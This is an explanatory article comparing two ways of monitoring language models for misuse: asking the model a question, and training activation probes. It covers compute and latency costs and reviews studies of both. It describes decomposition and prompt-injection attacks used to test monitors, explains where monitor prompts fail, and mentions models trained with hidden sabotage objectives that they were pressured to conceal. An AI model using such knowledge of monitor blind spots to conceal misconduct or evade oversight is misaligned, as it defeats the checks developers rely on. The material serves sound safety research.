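# Asking a Language Model to Monitor Itself or Reading Its Activations: Cost and Accuracy Compared

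## What it means to ask a model and to read its activations

A monitor for a large language model is a system that scores the model's inputs or outputs so that a developer can block, log or review the harmful ones. The target might be a request for help with a cyberattack, a violent passage, or a false statement that the model presents as fact. Many monitors are separate models, but a developer can also get a score from the monitored model itself. The developer can append a question such as "Does this contain violence?" to the conversation and use the model's answer as the score. Alternatively, the developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to compute a score from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the conversation. Asking requires no labelled examples but adds computation. Probing adds almost no computation, but it requires labelled examples for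 training and access to the model's internals.

### Tokens, layers and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, a process called attention. The vectors the layers output are the model's activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. A forward pass is one run of tokens through all the layers. The model then converts the last token's vector into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

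A model serves a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, with a further forward pass for each. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory access limits the speed of decode, because the chip loads the model's weights for each new token and uses them only once. A monitoring question is part of the prompt, so the model processes it in prefill, and the logits for the first token of the answer are ready when prefill ends. A monitor that only compares the logits for "Yes" and "No" can stop there, without generating any text.

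Attention needs two further vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value. A token draws only on the tokens before it, so its key and value don't change when more text follows, and the server can store them in a KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each vector and 2 bytes per number. Its cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token, and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. This large cache lets the server reuse the longest opening stretch of a new request that matches stored text and compute only the rest. The server therefore needs to process only the question when it comes at the end of an unchanged conversation. Putting the question before the conversation changes the keys and values of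 everything after it, so the server must recompute them.

A probe needs the activations themselves, but the cache holds only keys and values derived from them. Serving software normally discards the activations once the next layer has used them, so the developer has to either run the probe before then or save the activations.

### One conversation through both monitors

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared the two methods at OpenAI, using GPT-4o. One of their example conversations illustrates both methods. The developer wants to detect violence. A user asks for a story in which Snape "shanks" (stabs) Dumbledore, and the assistant declines to write it.

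Asking a model uses it as a zero-shot monitor, which means it gets a written description of the target but no labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing copy the conversation as plain text into a new user message, add an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No", and end with the question "Does the passage contain violence?" The model has to run a forward pass over the whole message, because the copy doesn't match the original chat token for token and the old cache can't be reused. The score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If those logits were 1.2 and 3.4 (invented figures, like those in the other worked examples below), the score would be −2.2, which leans clearly towards "No".

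Some researchers report a probability instead. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, divide the probability of "Yes" by the summed probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Each probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the fraction equals the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. When s is −2.2, the fraction is 0.10. The fraction always rises with s, so the two rank conversations in the same order.

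The probe requires no added text. While the model processes the chat as it normally would, software copies the activation vector x at one layer. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, as long as x, and a single number b. Its score, w·x + b, is the sum of each activation times its weight, plus b. For example, with three activations instead of thousands, x = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.5) and b = 0.2 give a score of 0.4 − 0.3 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.7. The sigmoid function converts this score to a probability of 0.33.

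A developer who asks the model can define violence in the question, for example by adding a sentence on whether a refused request for a stabbing scene counts. A probe learns the definition from its labels, so changing it means relabelling examples and training again. But small changes in a question's wording can also make the answers less reliable. Schick and colleagues found that deleting the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from their template severely hurt the performance of nearly every model they tried. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reviews later research on models that assess their own answers and reports that reliability depends strongly on the prompt and on how the researcher extracts a score.

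### Training a probe

Training starts from conversations that people, or another model, have labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The developer runs each one through the monitored model, saves the activations, and fits w and b by logistic regression. If p is the probability of harm that the probe currently gives a conversation, the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. The developer looks for the w and b with the lowest total loss, for example by taking many small steps that each add a small multiple of (label − p) times x to w. If the conversation above has the label 1, then label − p is 0.67 and the step moves w in the direction of x. With a step size of 0.1 and the matching change to b, the score rises from −0.7 to about −0.28.

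Fitting a probe doesn't change the monitored model. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the fitting problem is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The main risk is overfitting. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can fit chance patterns in the training set, so developers usually penalise large weights and test on separate conversations. They also have to pick a layer, and there seems to be no fixed rule for that. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way up GPT-4o, whereas McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama.

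Some probing methods go beyond a single weighted sum over raw activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put a small neural network in front of some of their probes. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once (in their case, 64 of about 512,000 per token). They tried prompted probing too, in which the developer asks the model the question and then applies a probe to the resulting activations.

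### Pooling: from many tokens to one score

A conversation of 500 tokens has 500 activation vectors at the chosen layer, and a pooling rule combines them into one score. For example, the sentence "Bob punches Joe again." has five tokens, counting the full stop, and a probe might score them −1, 3, 0, −1 and −1. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules, which would treat this example as follows.

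| Pooling | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Keep the score at the final token | −1 |
| Mean | Average all the scores | 0 |
| Maximum | Keep the highest score | 3 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Average each run of neighbouring tokens (here two) and keep the highest average | 1.5 |
| Softmax | Average, with more weight on higher scores (here at a "temperature" of 5, which keeps the weights fairly even) | 0.57 |
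| Attention | Average, with weights that come from a second learned vector (here 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.2 |

Using only the last token is more reasonable than it looks in the table, since its vector can carry information from all the text before it. Results conflict on how well it works. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They found that attention, softmax and the mean worked best, and that the last token did consistently badly. Tillman and Mossing, however, found that averaging rescaled activations over the whole passage was substantially worse than using the last token alone. The two studies used different models and targets, so we can't safely conclude from them which method is better.

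Input length also affects the combined score. If one token scores 3 and the other 9,999 score −1, the mean is −0.9996, almost the same as for a harmless text. The maximum is still 3, but with the maximum, any single harmless token can set off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling flagged too many harmless long inputs. Their alternative, MultiMax, learns several scoring vectors, takes the highest token score for each, and adds those scores together.

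### Thresholds and error rates

Both monitors give each conversation a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose four harmful conversations score 2.1, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6, and five harmless ones score 1.2, −0.3, −0.8, −1.5 and −2.0. With the threshold at 0, the monitor flags three of the four harmful conversations, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 25%.

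AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless conversations, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the four harmful conversations outscore 5, 4, 4 and 3 of the five harmless ones. That is 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

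A developer cannot choose a threshold from the AUROC alone, because AUROC does not measure calibration, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. If a developer added 10 to every score above, the AUROC would stay at 0.80, but a threshold of 0 would flag every conversation. A model can score conversations without labelled data when asked, but a developer who wants a known false-positive rate still needs a sample of harmless conversations to set the threshold. Schick and colleagues used 2,000 labelled examples to choose theirs.

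### Which model checks, and which text

A self-monitor is a zero-shot monitor that uses the same weights as the model it monitors, often in a fresh conversation. A text monitor is a separate model that reads the visible conversation. A developer can also prompt it zero-shot, or fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples. *Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, is a text monitor fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

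*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as checkers of their own and each other's responses, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each model. When the question about harm came after the text, Llama 2 flagged 98% of its own harmful responses and 9% of its harmless ones. It flagged all of GPT-3.5's harmful responses and 38% of its harmless ones. When the question came first, Llama 2's false-positive rates rose to 42% on its own responses and 80% on GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 had no false positives in any arrangement. The samples are small and both models are out of date, but the results suggest that the choice of checking model and the position of the question can matter more than whether a model is checking itself.

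Monitors also differ in the text they cover. An input check scores the user's prompt and an output check scores the model's response; *Llama Guard* does both. An input check can stop a request before the model responds, and a probe can run this check on activations from prefill. Kramár and colleagues studied only input checks, for requests related to cyberattacks. An output check can catch a harmful response to an innocent-looking prompt, but only after the model has generated at least part of the response, and a probe then uses activations from decode. Some targets, such as false answers, require an output check, so Tillman and Mossing had to sample answers from GPT-4o before checking them.

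### Where the two methods came from

Both methods existed before they were used as safety monitors. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study image classifiers, fitting a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image model at the time, the probes' error rate in naming the object fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured.

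Research on asking has a more scattered history. In 2021 Schick and colleagues asked GPT-2 and T5 models whether a text contained, for instance, a threat. The smallest model did no better than chance, and the largest model's answers matched those of an automated toxicity classifier 87.3% of the time. A year later Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied both approaches, with correctness as the target instead of harm. They asked models for the probability that their own answer was true, and separately trained a classifier on top of the model to predict whether it would answer correctly. *Self-Guard* (Wang et al., 2023) trained a language model to check its own answers for harm, so it is a forerunner of the self-monitor, but not a zero-shot one. The models in these studies are now obsolete. Probes have meanwhile moved into commercial use. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind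 has deployed them to detect misuse of Gemini.

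## What each check costs in computation, time and memory

For a company that monitors every conversation, the important measure is how much computation the monitor adds to serving the model. A probe adds almost none. A self-monitor adds between a few per cent and slightly more than 100 per cent of the computation used for serving, depending mainly on whether the server can reuse its KV cache.

### Counting operations

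A forward pass uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token and 2PL on a text of L tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, P counts only the weights in use. The formula applies to both a self-monitor that reprocesses the text and a separate text monitor, each with its own P.

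A probe works on activations that the model has already computed, so only the probe's own arithmetic counts. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, give the cost for several pooling rules. One of them is the maximum of rolling means, in their case over 16 tokens. If each token has H activations at the chosen layer, scoring it takes about 2H operations, and updating the average takes about two more. The total for the text is 2LH + 2L. Dividing the cost of a text monitor by the cost of the probe gives

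2PL / (2LH + 2L) = P / (H + 1) ≈ P / H.

The length cancels, so the ratio is the same for a short message and a long document.

Guan and colleagues attached their probes to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and 5,120 activations per token at each layer. They compared the probes with Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters. The formula gives a ratio of Qwen3Guard's operations to a probe's of 4 billion / 5,120, or about 780,000. They report about 760,000, based on 3.42 trillion operations per conversation for Qwen3Guard and 4.53 million for the rolling-mean probe. Most of the small difference comes from input length, which averaged 425 tokens for Qwen3Guard and 442 for the probe. The choice of pooling rule matters little at this scale, because a last-token probe needs about 10,000 operations and an attention probe about 9 million, both far fewer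 than Qwen3Guard needs.

Qwen3Guard has an eighth as many parameters as the model it monitored, so it adds about 12.5% to the operations needed to serve that model. Switching to a probe saves that 12.5%, a much smaller reduction in total computation than the factor of 760,000 might suggest. A probe that needed a thousandth as many operations would save practically nothing more.

### A 2,000-token conversation

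For a model of the same size, with P = 32 billion and H = 5,120, serving a 2,000-token conversation takes 2 × 32 billion × 2,000 operations, or 128 trillion. Suppose the monitoring question and its answer together take 80 tokens.

| Check | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitor, fresh pass over a reformatted copy | 2,080 | 133 trillion | 104% |
| Separate 4-billion-parameter text monitor | 2,080 | 17 trillion | 13% |
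| Self-monitor, question added to the KV cache | 80 | 5.1 trillion | 4% |
| Rolling-mean probe | none | 20 million | 0.000016% |

The self-monitor takes the most computation of any option when it needs a fresh pass over the conversation, but fairly little when it can reuse the cache. The plain-text copies that Tillman and Mossing made require a fresh pass. To reuse the cache and get the 4% figure, the developer has to add the question as a further turn in the original chat.

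With the cache, the share is the length of the question and answer divided by the length of the conversation. It would be 20% for a 400-token conversation and 0.4% for a 20,000-token one. Once the conversation is longer than about 560 tokens, the cached question here also takes less computation than the small text monitor, because the small model has to process the whole conversation while the large one processes only the question and answer. So picking a small separate monitor only to save computation may be a mistake.

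### Attention over long cached text

The 2PL formula leaves out attention. Even when the conversation is in the cache, each token of the question has to draw on all the stored keys and values, and that work grows with the length of the conversation. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, estimate the operations for one token at position L as

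2P + 4 × (layers) × (heads per layer) × (head size) × L.

A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. For each earlier token, a head multiplies the new token's vector by a stored key, then adds a weighted copy of the stored value. Each step takes about two operations per number in the vector, which gives the factor of 4.

If the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, with 40 heads of size 128 in each, attention takes about 1.3 million × L operations per token, while the weights take a constant 64 billion. The two are equal at about 49,000 tokens, and beyond that attention takes more computation. In a mixture-of-experts model with the same layers but only 3.2 billion parameters in use per token, attention would take more than the weights after about 4,900 tokens.

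| Conversation length | Attention cost per question token, relative to the weights | 80 tokens on the cache | Share of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 5.3 trillion | 4.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.41 | 7.2 trillion | 0.47% |
| 50,000 | 1.02 | 10.4 trillion | 0.21% |
| 200,000 | 4.1 | 26 trillion | 0.07% |

The question takes five times as much computation in the last row as in the first, but its share of the serving computation still falls, because serving a long conversation also involves a lot of attention. On average, a token in the conversation attends to about half the conversation, while a token in the question attends to all of it. Attention can therefore at most double the question's share, from n/L to 2n/L for a question and answer of n tokens. A fresh pass, however, takes about as much computation as serving at any length.

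### Checking for several kinds of harm

Developers usually want to check for more than one thing. Tillman and Mossing compared two templates for a monitor that covers N categories, such as violence and harassment. One template names the category both before and after the passage. Because the text before the passage differs for each category, the server can't reuse its work on the passage and has to run N full passes. The other template names the category only after the passage, so the server can process the passage once and reuse the result for N short endings.

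With ten categories, a 2,000-token conversation and 80 tokens per question and answer, the totals are as follows.

| Arrangement | Formula | Tokens processed | Share of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | N(L + n) | 20,800 | 1,040% |
| Question last, on a reformatted copy | L + Nn | 2,800 | 140% |
| Question last, on the original chat | Nn | 800 | 40% |

The first two arrangements need the same amount of computation for a single category. The gap widens with each added category and approaches a factor of N for long conversations. The results of Phute and colleagues suggest that putting the question last needn't hurt accuracy. Ten probes would need about 200 million operations here, still a negligible share of the computation.

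### Waiting for an answer

Operation counts predict a check's running time poorly because the model generates each token in a separate step. For a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, the chip must load 64 GB of weights at every step, along with the conversation's keys and values. Requests served together can share each load of the weights, but each user still waits for every step.

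*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) timed a forward pass of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, at about 26 milliseconds for a single request. A monitor that only compares the logits for "Yes" and "No" needs one pass. If each generated token took as long as that pass, a 50-token explanation would take 1.3 seconds, and 500 tokens of reasoning would take 13 seconds. The delay matters most for an input check, because the user sees nothing until it finishes. An output check can run after the response is sent, but then it can't block that response. A probe can update its score with each generated token, so its final score is ready almost as soon as the response is.

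Asking questions frequently during generation adds a lot of computation, even with the cache. If the developer asks a question of n tokens after every c tokens of output, the computation increases by about n/c of what generating the output requires. For example, an 80-token question every 200 tokens adds about 40%.

Lee and colleagues measured the extra computation needed to question a model repeatedly as it reasons, though they wanted to stop the reasoning early, not detect harm. They tested three reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. At every blank line in the reasoning, they appended a short prompt for a final answer and let the model generate up to 24 tokens. Even though the server reused the cache for everything before the prompt, the interruptions added between 43% and 83% to the operations needed for the original reasoning.

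A separate text monitor that starts from the beginning at each check needs more computation. Ten evenly spaced checks take the equivalent of 5.5 full passes, since the monitor processes a tenth of the text at the first check, two tenths at the second, and so on. It can avoid this repetition by keeping its own KV cache, which takes more memory.

### Cache memory, lifetime and prices

Reusing the cache for the monitoring question also requires the server to have kept it. If the 32-billion-parameter model stores 8 sets of keys and values per layer, its cache takes 256 KiB per token, or 500 MiB for the 2,000-token conversation. A server that holds this for a later question has less memory for other users. A self-monitor needs no extra weights, whereas a 4-billion-parameter text monitor needs 8 GB for its weights at two bytes each. A probe for the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 10 KB.

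Commercial providers charge for caching and set its rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps cached text for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price. According to its *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, a branch of a conversation can use the cache only if its opening is identical byte for byte and it uses the same model and the same effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer. Changing a tool's definition also breaks the cache. To use the cache, a monitoring request therefore has to include all the tools of the original chat, and the developer can't lower the effort setting to get a quick verdict.

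Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so cached text costs a fortieth of the normal input price. In 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached text. It cut the price of cached text by 75% on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

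At these prices, a 75-token question with a 5-token answer about a 20,000-token conversation would cost:

| Check | Price per conversation |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, conversation in the cache | $0.005 |
| Sonnet 5.5, no cache | $0.040 |
| Fable 5.2, no cache | $0.161 |
| Fable 5.2, cache expired and written again | $0.201 |

The last row is the most expensive because Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to the five-minute cache. A developer who asks only one question after the cache has expired therefore saves money by not writing the conversation to it again. The first row assumes that the application was already caching the conversation for its own use, as a long-running agent normally would. If it wasn't, the extra charge for writing to the cache adds $0.04, and the cost advantage over Sonnet disappears.

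If Fable 5.2 produced 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, those tokens would cost $0.02, four times as much as the rest of the cached check. Developers who can wait for results can save money through batch processing, which halves every price on Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, including the price of reading from the cache. However, the conversation may no longer be in the cache when a delayed job runs.

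### Measured costs of reading activations

A probe needs so few operations that other overheads matter more, such as copying the activations and starting extra jobs on the chip. Gao measured the copying without running a probe. Saving one layer's activations from Qwen2.5-7B added no detectable delay to a single request and increased the running time of a batch of eight by 0.067%. The saved data took between 4 and 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text.

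Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, tested the whole process inside vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models. They ran 1,000 classifiers at once alongside Gemma-2-9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, on one A100 graphics processor. Their own classifiers are small logical rules over sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. For example, one rule sends a support ticket to the HR department if either of two features is active, one of which responds to terms about employment discrimination. The software computes only the features that the rules need, and computes each one once even if many rules share it. It then looks up each verdict in a small table.

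These rules were compared with ordinary linear probes, small neural networks and conventional probes on selected SAE features. The table shows the share of normal throughput (tokens generated per second) that the server kept with 1,000 classifiers running.

| Activations used | Linear probes | Small neural networks | SAE probes | GateWatch rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 98.1% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
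| All 42 layers, last token | 95.2% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 97.5% |
| All 42 layers, all tokens | 95.8% | 81.3% | 66.1% | 97.1% |

At a single layer, every type of classifier adds little overhead. A thousand linear probes need about 7 million operations per token, or 0.04% of what Gemma needs, yet throughput fell by almost 2%. The difference probably comes from moving data and launching extra work on the processor. Few developers need anything like 1,000 monitors, and the slowdown from one would be hard to notice.

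Classifiers that use many layers add more overhead, largely because of memory. Storing the activations from all 42 layers lowered throughput by 7.2% before any classifier had run. The linear probes in the table avoid this storage by adding each layer's contribution to a running score as soon as the layer has finished. For probes that use all layers and tokens, this cut the data kept for each request from 588 KiB to 3.9 KiB. The neural networks could not do this. They left only 68.5% of the usual space for the KV cache, compared with 99.8% for the GateWatch rules, so the server could handle fewer or shorter conversations at once.

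The heavier classifiers would also slow responses enough for users to notice. At eight requests per second, with all layers and tokens in use, the SAE probes raised the 99th percentile of the time per generated token by 95.5%. The neural networks raised it by 23.7%, the linear probes by 8.4% and the GateWatch rules by 5.5%.

GateWatch's rules were less accurate than probes on 24 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. The rules averaged 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for probes on a full set of 16,000 SAE features and 83.8% for the best ordinary activation probe for each task. The rules had access to all layers and tokens, while the probes used only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to the same activations, the rules reached 74.0%. In the speed test, most of the 1,000 rules were synthetic, and the competing classifiers at layers other than 20 had random weights. This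 shouldn't affect the timings much, but Spanioli and David never measured the accuracy of the full set of 1,000 rules. For a developer with a few targets, an ordinary linear probe at one layer looks like the better choice, unless readable rules are important.

### When reading activations is not free

An SAE can make a probe use more computation than a question. To compute all the SAE's features, the software multiplies each token's H activations by a table with one row per feature. The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained has about 512,000 features. On the 32-billion-parameter model, an SAE of that size would need about 5.2 billion operations per token. That is 8% of the computation used to serve the model, and twice as much as the cached question about the 2,000-token conversation needs. The table would also take more than 5 GB of memory.

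Most of this work is avoidable. In training, the software had to compute all the features to find the 64 strongest for each token. For probing, Tillman and Mossing replaced that selection with a fixed threshold, which lets the software compute any feature without the others. They found about 1,000 features were enough. Computing only those would add 0.016% to the serving cost in the example.

Prompted probing always costs as much as asking. The probe itself adds almost nothing, but the question still has to go through the model.

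The largest exception is replay, which means running finished text through a model just to obtain activations. Guan and colleagues did this when they used their Qwen2.5-32B probes to monitor smaller models. Each response from a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a pass through a model 21 times as large, so the check took about 21 times as much computation as serving the response. They note that the probes lose their efficiency advantage over text monitors in this setting. The probes also detected harmful responses less consistently than when they used activations from the model that wrote the responses.

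A developer who trains a new probe and wants to search last month's conversations with it also has to replay them, unless someone saved the activations at the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, one layer's activations take 10 KiB per token at two bytes per number, or about 20 MB for a 2,000-token conversation. Saving them for every conversation is possible but takes 20 TB per million conversations, and the saved activations work only with probes that read the same layer.

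Developers who use a model only through an API normally can't run probes on it, because the API returns text and not activations. The provider can run probes on its own servers, as Google DeepMind does for Gemini. Its customers can ask the model, use a separate text monitor, or replay the conversation through an open model and apply a probe there. Once the open model has processed the conversation, asking it a short question adds only a few per cent to the computation, so the choice between the probe and the question depends on accuracy and on whether the developers have labelled data.

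## The case for asking the model

A developer who asks a model can start monitoring as soon as someone has written down what counts as harmful. Nobody has to collect a training set, and a policy specialist who has never trained a classifier can write the rule. The answer can include a category, a priority or a reason, whereas a probe returns only a number. And because the monitor is a language model, it should improve as language models do.

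### Rules in plain language

Asking the model takes little preparation. In Anthropic's guide to content moderation, the developer keeps a list of unsafe categories, such as hate or violent crimes, and software pastes the list into the prompt with the message to be checked. To stop minors from posting on a site, Anthropic suggests adding "Underage Posting" to the list, which takes effect from the next message.

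Asking the model also makes use of its general knowledge of language. One of the guide's test comments praises an actor who "really killed it", and another tells someone to delete a post "or you better hide". A filter for violent words would probably flag the first and miss the second.

A developer can tell a prompted model, but not a probe, to flag harms that nobody has listed. In a separate monitoring system, Anthropic has models summarise users' conversations and then summarise the summaries, which can reveal operations, such as click farms, that aren't apparent from any single conversation. The prompt specifies harms to look for, but it also tells the model to flag overtly harmful use that the specification doesn't precisely describe.

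*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that asking a general model whether a question was harmful largely outperformed specialised monitoring systems on the market. Some of those systems caught almost no harmful questions that were worded plainly or disguised in an unfamiliar way. Yet the general models often answered questions that they had correctly identified as harmful. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of them, and Mistral Large answered more than 50%. Both models are now old, but the result shows why a developer might ask a model whether a question is harmful even if it already refuses some requests, since a model can recognise a question as harmful and still answer it.

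### Anthropic's self-assessment

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic applies the idea to Claude. After each response, software appends a short instruction, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then returns an assessment with five parts:

- a flag for requests that could be harmful
- the category of harm
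- a score for how urgently a person should look at the conversation
- a note of any refusal by Claude
- a one-sentence explanation

The conversation is still in the KV cache, so the server has to process only the instruction and the answer. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the system by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), says that users don't see this exchange and that the software leaves it out of the rest of the conversation. According to the report, the exchange adds less than 2% to the computation on production traffic, with about ten tokens of output, whereas some separate safety models take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. Ten tokens is too short for all five parts, so the production version probably omits the explanation or shortens it heavily.

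On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, which can itself be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. A self-monitor that matched the published 78% and 1% would flag 78 of the 100 conversations the classifier flagged and 99 of the other 9,900. It could catch as few as 58 of the 100 harmful conversations, if the 78 included all 20 of the classifier's false alarms and the 99 included none of the 20 harmful conversations the classifier missed. It could catch as many as 98 if all 78 were harmful and the 99 included all 20 that the classifier missed.

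Confirmed cases are better evidence that the system works, although they can't show how much it misses. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Ifeng gives two examples. The system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write scripts for large-scale romance scams. It has also flagged attempts to extract Claude's underlying reasoning to train other models, and actions that Claude took as an agent without the user's authorisation.

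### Training a model to report on itself

Anthropic trains Claude to assess itself, so self-assessment is not purely zero-shot. Ifeng describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, and Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to reproduce them. The examples also contained users' harmful requests and Claude's responses, but Anthropic calculated the loss only on the assessment at the end so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful text. The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulated conversations, which rewarded Claude for a valid format, the right flag, the right category and subcategory, a correct statement of whether it had refused, and a priority close to the stronger model's.

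This training helps to explain why a short instruction is enough. A zero-shot monitor needs a developer's particular rules in its prompt and has to process them at every check, whereas fine-tuning moves them into the model's weights. But fine-tuning changes the monitored model itself, and a change of policy may require new example assessments and more training, much as a probe would need new labels. The developer still avoids most human labelling, because the stronger model supplies the examples.

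Claude seems to have learned something more general than a list of known harms. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and tested Claude on the missing category. Ifeng reports that the share it caught barely fell, and stayed at 80% to 90% or higher for fraud. This may not extend to harms that the stronger model doesn't recognise, since Claude learned from that model's assessments.

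Other researchers have trained models to report their own misconduct rather than the user's. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned models to make factual errors and then admit them. They also gave the models hidden objectives in sabotage tasks and questioned them about what they were doing. The fine-tuning made the models more likely to confess the details, even when the prompt pressured them to conceal the objective. Because the training contained only factual errors, this shows that learning to admit them carried over to much more serious faults.

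Anthropic's training mainly teaches Claude which conversations to flag and how to grade them, while Li, Phuong and Tan tried to train models to be more willing to disclose what they already know. A zero-shot question relies on the skill and honesty the model has without either kind of training.

### A stronger model still needs the right question

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment improves with each model because the model that had the conversation also judges it. Anthropic's tests on four model sizes support this. Ifeng reports that at a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

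Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that larger models are better monitors only if the prompt asks about the right thing. They built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. In a prompt injection, a malicious instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. They showed models the conversation so far and asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. One prompt asked about the intent of the tasks taken together, and the other about the agent's current action. The table gives the AUROC for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

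| Parameters | Decomposition, intent prompt | Decomposition, action prompt | Injection, intent prompt | Injection, action prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.941 | 0.901 | 0.711 | 0.814 |
| 4 billion | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.581 | 0.919 |
| 9 billion | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.585 | 0.959 |
| 27 billion | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.607 | 0.984 |

On injections, the action prompt improves steadily with model size, while the intent prompt does worse at 27 billion parameters than at 2 billion. This is because the harmless transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent declines to follow, so a monitor that looks for harmful intent finds it in both groups. With the intent prompt, Google's Gemma 4 gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate below 63%. The action prompt caught 99.7% of the injections with a false-positive rate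 of at most 10%, and its AUROC on decomposition attacks fell by less than 0.01.

This is good evidence that a change of wording can fix a monitor without any training. It also weakens the claim that asking needs no labels, because a developer can run a prompt without labelled data but can't tell whether it works. The intent prompt looked excellent on decomposition attacks, and it took labelled transcripts of injections to show that it was close to guessing on those.

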